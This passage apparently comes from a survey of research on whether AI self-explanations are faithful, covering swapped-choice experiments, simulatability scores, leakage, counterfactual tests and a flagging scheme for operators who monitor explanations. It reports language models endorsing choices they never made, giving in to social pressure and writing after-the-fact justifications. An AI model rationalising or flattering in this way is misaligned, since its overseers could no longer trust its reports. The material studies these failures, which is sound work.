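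*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) found a similar mixture when 50 people compared pairs of chatbot replies. After some choices, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one the person had selected and asked for a justification. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps. Language-model raters then traced the content of each justification, with manual checks.

| Content of the justification | Share of swaps |
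|---|---|
| Objects that this was not the chosen reply | 9.0% |
| Matches the reply originally chosen | 34.5% |
| Matches the substituted reply | 21.0% |
| Too vague to match either | 35.5% |

The original choice still shaped about a third of the justifications, even though the people who gave them had raised no objection. A swapped-action test that only counts objections would miss this. The tester should also check whether the reason changes with the action. If an explainer says the robot charged because its battery was at 30%, then calls the same 30% ample when told that the robot delivered, its use of the battery reading is probably not based on knowledge of the policy.

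### Swapped choices in language models

Wu ran a version of the experiment on fifteen language models from eight providers, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and several Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better one in each pair and gave its reasons. The next message falsely told the model that it had preferred the other reply and asked what made that reply stronger. A control condition used the same wording but named the reply the model had actually chosen, to separate the effect of the false claim from the effect of being asked again.

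Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false choice at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0%. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 called Reply A unhelpful and repetitive and chose Reply B. When told it had preferred A, it praised A as clear and focused and criticised B for introducing a tangent.

In the test that produced these low rates, each model's first answer, including its reasons, was still in the conversation, so the model could spot the swap by rereading it. Wu therefore repeated the test with a first answer that consisted only of the chosen label. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, even though its choice was still in the conversation. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six stayed near perfect. Some models had therefore relied on comparing the claim with their earlier reasons, while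 others may have judged the two replies again.

Models gave in to social pressure much more often than they went along with an experimenter who calmly misstated their choice. In a separate condition, the experimenter stated the model's choice correctly but called the other reply much better and urged the model to reconsider. Among the thirteen models tested in this condition without a coding error, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. A prompt that combines a swapped action with any hint of approval could therefore measure compliance more than understanding.

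Other tampering experiments also give mixed results. Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model abandoned the displayed answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own. It evidently still read the question, but on a task this easy it should have rejected every wrong answer. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted text that contradicted a model's everyday preferences. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised that the text was not its own in 9–35% of cases, with no false alarms.

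In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) changed single words instead of choices. While each of 19 open-weight models answered a simple question, software replaced every "the" in its reply with an unrelated word such as "canoe". The models became less certain about their next words after a swap, yet fewer than 0.1% of the replies stated that a word had been replaced. Models that remarked on the odd word usually blamed a typo, a joke of their own or a mistake in the user's question. This is weaker evidence about explanations than Wu's experiment, because most replies became incoherent or kept returning to the word, and nobody asked the models what had happened.

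An explainer that is separate from the agent has a harder task than Wu's models because it did not choose the action and has no earlier answer to check. It can flag a swapped action only if it has some information about the agent or if the action looks wrong for the state.

### Scoring a swapped-action test

The score should compare the explainer's responses to true and swapped actions. In an invented example, a tester asks an explainer about the true action and a swapped one in each of 100 states, using separate conversations. The explainer counts as endorsing an action if it gives a reason for it without objecting. It endorses 96 of the true actions and 88 of the swapped ones.

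The explainer endorsed the agent's true action in 96% of states, but it also endorsed a false action swapped in its place in 88%. Only 8 percentage points of the endorsement rate therefore depend on what the agent did. In somewhere between 8 and 12 of the 100 states, the explainer endorsed the true action and objected to the false one.

The same figures show how little an endorsement is worth. If a reader doesn't know whether an action is true or swapped and thinks both equally likely, an endorsement raises the probability that it is true only from 50% to 52%:

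$$\frac{0.96}{0.96 + 0.88} \approx 0.52$$

An objection is more informative. The explainer objects to 12% of swapped actions and 4% of true ones, so an action it objects to has a 75% chance of being swapped. But it objects to only 16 of the 200 actions.

The choice of swaps affects the result. If the robot charges on 70% of its visits to a state and delivers on the other 30%, an explainer that accepts "deliver" has made no mistake, because the robot might well have delivered. But anyone could reject the claim that the robot drove down the stairs. The best swaps are actions that are reasonable in the state but this agent would almost never take.

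Even a large gap can mislead, because the explainer may be objecting to bad actions rather than to actions the agent didn't take. A language model with knowledge of how to run an electricity grid could reject most swapped actions because they are unwise. The tester can check this with states in which the agent made a mistake and the swapped action would have been better. An explainer that objects to the mistake and endorses the swap is judging the quality of the action. Raval and colleagues would have counted the objection to the mistake as a success, but in this test it is an error, because the agent did take that action.

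### Comparing the forecast, the action and the explanation

A blind forecast shows what the explainer expected before it was told any action, which a swapped action can't show. The tester can sort each case by whether the forecast was right and which action the later explanation implies. This gives five possibilities, because the forecast and the actual action are the same when the forecast is right. The table assumes that the same explainer made the forecast and wrote the explanation.

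| Forecast | Explanation fits | What it suggests | Innocent or alternative causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Both the action and the forecast | The explainer may understand the policy | The action was obvious or common, or the forecast was lucky |
| Right | Neither | The explanation leaves out whatever made the forecast work | The forecaster relied on how often the agent takes each action, or the explanation is too vague to imply one |
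| Wrong | The action | The explainer may have found its reason only after seeing the action | A random policy, a weak forecaster, missing state information or an agent error |
| Wrong | The forecast | The explainer is describing the agent it expected, not what the agent did | An agent error or a rare random action, where the explanation still describes the usual policy, or a misread action |
| Wrong | Neither | The explainer has no stable idea of the agent | Vague wording, or a forecaster that struggles with how the state is presented |

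A wrong forecast followed by an explanation that fits the action is the typical sign of rationalisation. This combination is also the hardest to interpret, because other causes can produce it even when the explanation is true.

Some wrong forecasts are unavoidable when an agent acts partly at random. Language-model agents often do, because their software draws words or actions at random. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), a study of groups of language-model agents, the software drew each action independently of the agent's written answer. In the condition where agents passed their reasons on to others, the drawn action contradicted the written argument in 27.2% of 92,874 decisions. The researchers discarded those arguments, and in 11.0% of decisions the model wrote a new one to suit the drawn action. The paper describes these replacements as after-the-fact justifications. Running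 the agent many times in the same state would reveal this randomness.

An explainer that understands the policy may still forecast poorly because of how the question is asked, as in the pendulum task, so the tester can ask again in a different form.

The explainer sometimes has more information when it explains an action than when it predicted it. Suppose a robot turns back because a corridor is occupied, but its log records the obstruction only afterwards. An explainer that reads the log can give the true reason, even though it couldn't have predicted the action. The tester can avoid this by giving the explainer the same information for both tasks, adding only the action when asking for the explanation.

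The action may have resulted from an agent error. For example, a faulty sensor might have reported the battery as 3% instead of 30%, causing a robot that does respond to its battery level to charge. Nobody could have predicted that from the correct reading. "It misread its battery" would be a true explanation of an action that the policy doesn't normally produce at 30%.

A more general difficulty is that an honest explainer also learns from the action, as in the example at the start, where the probability of a low battery rose from 0.2 to two thirds once the robot had charged. A doctor who revises a diagnosis after a surprising test result isn't rationalising. A wrong forecast therefore shows that the explainer lacked the right idea beforehand, but its new idea may still be true. An explainer that has learned, rather than rationalised, should use the new reason in later forecasts. If it now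 says that the robot charges when its battery is low, it should forecast charging the next time the robot has 30% left, and a delivery at 90%.

A tester can keep the explanation independent of the forecast by asking for the two in separate conversations. If the explainer can see its forecast while writing the explanation, it may stick to that forecast, as Kumaran and colleagues' model stuck to its answers when they were visible. In everyday use, though, letting the explainer see its forecast might be better. Most of Wu's models detected a false claim when they could see their own reasons, so an explainer that can see its forecast might report that the action differed from it, although this extrapolates from a different task.

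### Using a mismatch as a flag

A mismatch can still serve as a warning. A monitoring system could collect a forecast before every action and flag the explanation whenever it fits the action but the forecast was wrong. An operator would then check the flagged explanations first. How much of the operator's time this wastes depends on three rates.

Suppose that 1,000 explanations all fit the agent's actions, that 20% of them are rationalised, and that the forecast disagrees with the action for 70% of the rationalised explanations and 25% of the others. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured the rates for a real explainer.

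| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalised | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Not rationalised | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{0.20 \times 0.70}{0.20 \times 0.70 + 0.80 \times 0.25} = \frac{0.14}{0.34} \approx 0.41$$

Of the flags, 41% are right and 59% are false alarms, even though forecast mismatches are far more common when the explanation is rationalised. Sound explanations produce more flags because there are four times as many of them. A flag still raises the probability of rationalisation from 20% to 41%, and the probability is only 9% for explanations without a flag. But 60 of the 200 rationalised explanations are not flagged.

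Changing the assumptions changes the result considerably.

| Explanations rationalised | Forecast disagrees if rationalised | Forecast disagrees otherwise | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 25% | 41% |
| 50% | 70% | 25% | 74% |
| 5% | 70% | 25% | 13% |
| 20% | 70% | 10% | 64% |
| 20% | 40% | 5% | 67% |

The first three lines differ only in how common rationalisation is. With a good explainer that rationalises 5% of the time, about seven in eight flags are false alarms. An operator who got used to ignoring flags would probably ignore the correct ones too.

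The fourth line represents a better forecaster, or an agent that is easier to predict. Randomness in the policy limits how accurate the forecasts can be. At a junction where the robot charges 70% of the time, the forecast will disagree with at least 30% of its actions, however good the explanations are.

The last line represents a stricter flag, which uses the forecaster's probabilities and not just its top prediction. The system might raise this flag only when the forecaster had given the true action a probability below 0.1 (a surprise of more than 3.32 bits). A forecaster with an accurate model of the robot's random policy would give delivery a probability of 0.3, so a delivery would no longer trigger a flag. At these invented rates, two thirds of the flags would be correct, but the system would catch only 80 of the 200 rationalised explanations instead of 140.

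The forecaster's flag is therefore best used to decide where to run a more demanding test, such as changing the battery reading and running the robot again. Suppose such a test correctly identifies 80% of rationalised explanations and wrongly classifies 10% of the others as rationalised. Applied to the original 340 flagged cases, it would pick out 112 rationalised explanations and 20 sound ones, so 85% of the explanations it picked out would be rationalised. This assumes that the test's mistakes are unrelated to the forecaster's. That assumption could fail if the policy is random, because an unlucky draw can distort the second test's result as easily as the forecast, so the tester would need to run each changed state several times.

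## Scoring how much an explanation improves the forecast

A blind forecast shows what an explainer expected of the agent. To score the explanation, a forecaster predicts the same actions twice, once without the explanation and once with it. If the explanation reports what drives the agent, the forecaster should be more accurate with it.

### Simulatability gain

Let $A_0$ be the forecaster's accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ its accuracy with them. The *simulatability gain* is the difference:

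$$\text{gain} = A_1 - A_0$$

Suppose a forecaster predicts the delivery robot's action in 200 states. It gets 120 right without the explanations (60%) and 150 right with them (75%), so the gain is 15 percentage points.

A forecaster who starts at 95% could never gain 15 points, however good the explanations were. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible and call the result *Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG:

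$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

In the example, NSG is $0.15 / 0.40 = 37.5\%$, so the explanations closed a little over a third of the gap to perfect accuracy. An NSG of 100% means that every forecast made with the explanations was right, zero means that the explanations did not change accuracy, and a negative value means that they lowered it.

The scale is lopsided because negative scores have no fixed limit. A fall of 15 points in accuracy gives an NSG of −37.5% if the forecaster started at 60%, and −150% if it started at 90%. High baselines also make the measure noisy. At 95% accuracy, the forecaster makes only ten mistakes in 200 states, and each one it corrects adds ten points of NSG.

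Both measures are net figures. The 30 extra correct forecasts could mean that the explanations corrected 30 forecasts and made none wrong, or that they corrected 60 and made 30 wrong. The difference would matter to someone who relied on the robot in the 30 states where the explanations made the forecast wrong.

### Explanations that give the action away

Anyone who reads "The robot charged because its battery was low" can predict that the robot charged just by copying the verb. This *leakage* can let an explanation greatly improve the forecast even if nothing in it about the policy is true.

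Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a score that controls for it. They ask the forecaster for a third prediction, made from the explanation alone without the input. If that prediction is right, the case counts as leaking. They then work out the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and take the plain average of the two:

$$\text{adjusted gain} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

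The 200 states in the example might divide like this:

| | States | Right without explanation | Right with explanation | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 160 | 95 | 127 | +20 |
| Non-leaking | 40 | 25 | 23 | −5 |
| All | 200 | 120 | 150 | +15 |

The adjusted gain is $(20 - 5)/2 = 7.5$ points, half the raw gain. Explanations that revealed the action improved the forecasts, while the others made them slightly worse.

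Two multiple-choice examples from Hase and colleagues show how a forecast can change with an explanation that leaks the answer and with one that doesn't. The first question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to. The explanation is that if you run too hard "you are likely to be exhausted", which leaks the answer because "exhaustion" is one of the three options. Adding it corrected a wrong forecast. The second question asks when people buy more products. The answer to be predicted was "economic boom", but the human-written explanation read "being able to use", which repeats a different option. This explanation doesn't leak the answer, and it turned a right forecast into a wrong one.

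Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault, since people usually mention the thing they are explaining. They estimate that human explanations leaked about 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. But when leakage is that common, a few examples can have a large effect on the adjusted score. On the second dataset, about three examples in every hundred determine half of it. Even in the invented example, two more correct forecasts among the 40 non-leaking states would raise the adjusted gain from 7.5 points to 10.

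The test for leakage is also crude, because it counts a case as leaking whenever a forecaster who sees only the explanation predicts the action correctly. With three possible actions, this will happen by luck about a third of the time. It will also happen with an explanation such as "It charges when another robot is in the corridor, and there was one", which gives the robot's true rule along with the fact that triggered it.

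One of their results is relevant to rationalisation. Models that were given an answer to explain scored higher than models that wrote explanations from the question alone, and one such method scored close to human explanations. But that method wrote an explanation for every possible answer, and a second model read them all before choosing an answer, so the explanations could influence the decision, unlike the sentence about the robot's low battery.

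### Testing on changed inputs

Testing the explanation on an input other than the one it explains also limits leakage. If the engineers raise the battery to 90% and ask what the robot will do now, the word "charged" no longer contains the answer, so the forecaster has to work it out from the stated reason. This is called *counterfactual simulatability*, and the changed state or question is a *counterfactual input*. The test also matches how people use explanations, since people don't want to read a new one for every decision.

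*Do Models Explain Themselves?* introduced two measures for it. Let $C$ be the set of changed inputs for which the explanation implies some output, $h(x')$ the output that a reader infers for the changed input $x'$, and $f(x')$ the model's actual output. *Precision* is the share of these inputs on which the reader is right:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x' \in C} \mathbf{1}\left[h(x') = f(x')\right]$$

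*Generality* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of inputs in $C$, so it is high when the explanation covers a varied set of cases. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork".

The robot shows why both are needed. It charges when the corridor is occupied and otherwise delivers, while the explainer blames a low battery. The engineers try four changed states:

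| Battery | Corridor | Implied action | True action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Occupied | Charge | Charge |
| 90% | Occupied | Deliver | Charge |
| 10% | Clear | Charge | Deliver |
| 90% | Clear | Deliver | Deliver |

The false explanation has a precision of 50%, while the true one would have 100%. If the engineers had tested only battery levels of 25%, 20% and 15% with the corridor still occupied, the false explanation would also have had a precision of 100%, and its low generality would have been the warning sign.

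The paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions that need several steps of factual reasoning and on choosing the better of two replies. Language models wrote changed versions of the questions, and people judged what answers each explanation implied. For example, GPT-4 answered yes to "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?", explaining that people there seldom eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there, but it said no. Precision was about 80% on yes/no questions. Reasoning written before the answer was not much more precise than explanations written afterwards, and precision did not correlate with how plausible people found an explanation.

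In a check on the method similar to the swapped-action test, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected, using questions it normally got right. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can distinguish a model's explanation of its own answer from one it was made to write for the opposite answer.

Precision has no baseline, so a reader who knew only the model's original answer might also have reached 80%. It can also fall because the model's background beliefs differ from the reader's. For example, the explanation "Omnivores can use chopsticks" leads a reader to predict that the model will answer yes when asked whether pigs can use them. If the model answers no because it doesn't classify pigs as omnivores, the prediction is wrong even though the model followed its stated reason.

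### A positive result on 18 models

Mayne and colleagues added the missing baseline. Their forecasters saw the original question and the model's answer with or without the explanation, so the gain measures only what the explanation adds.

Mayne and colleagues also used real records as counterfactual inputs, instead of questions invented by a language model. An invented question may be irrelevant or unrealistic, or may test knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply. In one example from the earlier paper, a model compares weights to conclude that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The reader can't answer without knowing what the model believes a dollar bill weighs. Six of the seven datasets that Mayne and colleagues used are tables, covering heart disease, diabetes, recurrence of breast cancer, employees who leave,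 income, and responses to bank marketing. Each counterfactual input is another record from the same table that differs in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains dilemmas about whom a car should hit. They used 1,000 pairs of questions from each dataset, or 7,000 in all.

Eighteen models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families answered yes/no questions about the records and explained their answers, sometimes before answering and sometimes after. Five language models, four of them among the eighteen, made the forecasts. Gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and NSG from 11.0% to 36.5%, all statistically significant. The table shows seven of the models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five forecasters were wrong after reading the explanation.

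| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain (points) | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 70.1% | 6.3 | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 10.3 | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 10.1 | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% | 6.4% |
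| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, explanations did not become more useful as models grew. NSG is also a poor measure of how predictable a model is. With explanations, forecasters predicted Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemma 3 27B about equally well, but Claude's NSG is lower because forecasters already predicted it better without explanations.

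NSG varied a good deal between subjects. It was 42.8% on the diabetes records and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made forecasts worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on the dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" when all five forecasters are wrong after reading it. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive on, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men. Its explanation had not mentioned sex, the only thing that changed. This was not typical. In the income data, a change of race, sex or age made a highly misleading explanation no more likely than usual. In the breast cancer data,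 the risk rose most, by a factor of 1.83, when the records differed in whether the patient had received radiation therapy. The figures in the last column probably overstate the harm, since they include cases that the forecasters would have got wrong anyway.

### Whether the model's own explanation is special

A forecaster might do better with any sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. They used only the top three models in each family, and left out forecasters related to either the original model or the substitute.

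| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

(The advantages come from unrounded figures.)

Every model family had an advantage, and all the confidence intervals excluded zero. One pair of explanations shows how this advantage can arise. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Claude cited low pay, a junior post, age and education. The next record described an employee with a longer tenure and more education, and the two models gave different answers. All five forecasters predicted the model's answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

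The advantage is small, however. It is measured in NSG points, and with baselines near 72% it amounts to roughly half a percentage point to just over one percentage point of accuracy. Another model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. The shared part may still be faithful, because two models that give the same answer may well have the same reason. But by Nisbett and Wilson's standard, an explanation counts only for what an outside observer couldn't have supplied, which excludes most of the measured gain.

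Some of the gain also comes from correcting the forecasters' tendency to predict changes that didn't happen. When the model had kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a change 17–39% of the time without the explanation and 12–20% with it. Any text that made the original answer look well supported might have produced some of this reduction.

### A null result on surprising behaviour

The main opposing evidence comes from Anthropic and its fellows programme. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that looks for odd behaviour in language models and runs experiments to find its cause. CHIVE samples 30 responses to each prompt, and most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots. An investigating model flags unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

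In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 9, although the code returns 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had misled the model.

A forecaster judges claims drawn from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, the researchers used only edits that had moved the rate by at least 50 points (true claims) or by at most 15 (false claims). The false claims are hard to dismiss because the investigator had thought those edits worth testing.

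The researchers then asked Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to explain their behaviour, and gave the explanations to five forecasters ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The explanations did not improve the forecasts of either model's behaviour. Similarly, in *ALMANACS*, a benchmark from 2023, no explanation method improved forecasts when the results were averaged over all topics.

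Tools that read a model's internal activations did no better. Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a forecaster rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one (guessing would score 0.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.814 when predicting Gemma 3 27B's behaviour from the transcript alone, and between 0.808 and 0.812 with each of three such tools. The outputs of the tool they examined most closely usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

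### Training on the results of experiments

Karvonen and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models on CHIVE's experiments in two ways. In the first, each model learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit would change its behaviour. The smaller model was trained on about 37,000 examples and the larger on about 40,000. On new investigations, both came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's score. They also became better at telling whether a planted hint had swayed their answer, which the training data didn't cover. But when the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other did. The models seem to have learned facts about behaviour that any model could learn.

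In the second, the models learned to write full explanations in the style of CHIVE's reports, with causes, the edits that demonstrated them and the resulting rates. The new explanations helped weak forecasters but hurt strong ones, so a test with only weak forecasters would have made the training look successful. The explanations described specific edits and effects confidently but were often wrong. Even an unreliable explanation can help a weak forecaster, which can't easily tell what matters in a long transcript. A strong forecaster already predicts well from the transcript and loses accuracy whenever it relies on a false detail.

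### Why the results conflict

Qwen3-8B's explanations had an NSG of 29.2% in Mayne and colleagues' study but no measurable benefit in the CHIVE study, so the choice of models can't fully explain why the results differ. The strength of the forecasters can't fully explain it either. The two strongest forecasters in Mayne and colleagues' study still gained about 5 points, while even the weakest in the CHIVE study gained nothing from the untrained models' explanations.

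Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the tasks, which do differ in ways that support this. A patient's record has about ten features, so an explanation that names two or three of them is relevant to most of the changes a tester could make. A CHIVE transcript is 400 to 8,000 characters long. A single phrase might cause an odd response, and an explanation can be reasonable without addressing the edit being tested.

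The forecasters also started with different amounts of information. In the tabular study they saw only the model's yes-or-no answer, so the explanation gave them their first information about its reasoning. In the CHIVE study they saw the whole response, which may already include most of what the model's explanation would contain.

The selection of cases probably matters most, because CHIVE keeps behaviour that another capable model found unexpected. If a model explains itself using general ideas about why models behave as they do, much as Nisbett and Wilson's subjects used common-sense theories, its explanations will be right in ordinary cases but wrong in the cases that CHIVE collects. Gemma had no evidence that it had made a mistake about `randomNum`, let alone that the parameter names had caused it. The tabular questions are ordinary cases, where a common-sense account of why a patient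 seems at risk may be largely correct.

Claude Opus 4.8 also had less bias to correct in the CHIVE evaluation. Unlike Mayne and colleagues' forecasters, it did not expect too much change. Half of the claims in the evaluation sets were true before the final quality checks, and Claude, working from transcripts of Gemma, was right on 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones.

On this reading, the two results are compatible. Self-explanations help predict routine decisions based on a few known features, but nobody has shown that they help predict the surprising behaviour people most want explained. Running the CHIVE test on responses that weren't screened for surprise would show how much of the difference between the results comes from selecting for surprise.

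### The format of the explanation

Even on a single task, whether an explanation improves the forecast can depend on its form. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared models' own explanations with *feature attributions*, which rank parts of the input by how much the output changes when they are altered. Three small models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage, and a prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly.

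| Explanation given to the forecaster | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Attribution reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

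The figures are gains in percentage points. Single words out of context did not help the forecaster. The gain shrank by between a fifth and a half when the forecaster received the most influential words along with the sentence, even though it then had more information. The gain almost disappeared when a language model rewrote the same kind of evidence as fluent prose. These gains therefore partly measure how a particular forecaster responds to a particular wording.

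Much of the benefit of the chains of thought also extended to predicting other models. Llama's reasoning raised accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. It probably helped the forecaster to read the passage, or to notice when the passage didn't contain the answer. The ranking doesn't hold on other tasks. Mayne and colleagues found that, for the Qwen 3 models, the explanations written for users helped more than the chains of thought, which were five times as long.

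### Language models and people as forecasters

In their earlier study, Hong and Roth kept the explanations fixed and varied how the questions were changed. They took yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and altered them in seven ways. Three language models each wrote new questions, and four rules produced the others, for example by replacing "all" with "some" or by adding a relevant fact. The type of question that best showed the benefit of an explanation depended on the forecaster. Questions with an added fact showed this benefit much better with the weaker of two language-model forecasters, because the stronger one already did well on them without an explanation.

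The weaker forecaster gained about 30 points on average and the stronger one 15. The forecasters could decline to guess, so some of this gain may come from answering more often. Before it saw an explanation, the weaker one scored 40.5% on the questions with added facts, which is worse than tossing a coin.

The 28 people in the study had to guess every time, and they gained much less. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, an NSG of about 5%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They may have become surer partly because they were considering each question a second time. Still, an explanation that raises confidence this much and accuracy this little could leave readers worse off than before if they act on their confidence.

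These results also count against using language models as stand-ins for people. On the questions both answered, the language-model forecaster gave the same yes-or-no answer as the human participants only about 60% of the time. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found, by contrast, that GPT-4 agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, but those annotators had passed an exam and were judging what an explanation logically implied.

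The participants' written reasons show how explanations helped and how they misled. People did best when the explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question. When it didn't mention the condition that had changed, they had to guess. Some switched from a right answer to a wrong one because of a convincing detail. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant concluded that the model would judge police work dangerous.

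## Tests on reinforcement-learning agents

Tests of language models often concern one answer to one question. A reinforcement-learning agent may take thousands of actions in pursuit of a goal, so the tester also has to decide how far ahead the forecaster should predict. However, a simulator can put such an agent in almost any state and run it again. Experimenters may also know the agent's real strategy, because they wrote it or chose the rewards that produced it.

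### Predicting the next action or the goal

Researchers who test explanations of reinforcement-learning agents on people mostly ask how satisfying or clear the explanations are. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue for measuring what people can do with an explanation instead. They propose several prediction tasks and illustrate them with a small game in which the agent controls a soldier who protects farmers from skeletons.

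In the simplest task, a participant sees a state and an explanation and predicts the soldier's next action, such as going north or attacking. The task is easy to score and works in almost any environment. But the action may be easy to guess, and a single step reveals little about an agent that takes thousands. Someone could predict that the soldier will go north without knowing whether it is protecting a farmer or just hunting skeletons.

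In the goal task, the experimenters train several agents with different rewards, and the participant picks the agent's goal from a list. The list might include protecting the villager, only killing skeletons and dying as soon as possible. Odd goals are useful because a participant can't identify them by assuming the agent is sensible. The drawback is that the experimenters have to train an agent for every goal.

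An explanation can't name the action or goal that people have to predict, because that would leak the answer. If people predicted the agent's next sub-goal instead, such as crossing the nearest bridge, the explanation could mention both the action and the goal. But there is no agreed way to determine an agent's true sub-goal, so researchers might have to label the states by hand.

Gyevnar and Towers ran no experiment, but Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later used both tasks in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* to test AXIS, a system that explains why a simulated car acted as it did. In AXIS, a language model queries a traffic simulator to find out what would have happened if another car had been absent or had behaved differently, then writes an explanation from the results. The cars followed planning algorithms rather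 than learned policies, and Claude 3.5 took the place of human participants. Each table cell gives the result for the language model alone, then with AXIS.

| Explainer | Correctness rating (1–5) | Goal accuracy | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
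| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, Claude identified 56% of goals and 53% of actions. AXIS raised the correctness rating for every model, but action accuracy fell for three of the five. Gyevnár and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, confused the forecaster by mentioning too many causes. The standard errors on the accuracies are about 10 percentage points, so the smaller changes could be noise. The ratings also favour AXIS, because the researchers kept the best of its successive explanations, as scored on preference and correctness.

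### Explaining an agent from a decision tree

An explainer that has to work from an agent's behaviour needs a summary of it. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the state, ending in an action.

Their main test environment is a search-and-rescue task with 20 rooms and two agents. The engineer clears rubble, which may hide victims, and the medic treats the victims. The researchers programmed three strategies:

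- *Rescue* agents deal with rubble and victims as soon as they find them.
- *Search* agents explore every room first.
- *Fixed* agents follow a set route and ignore everything else.

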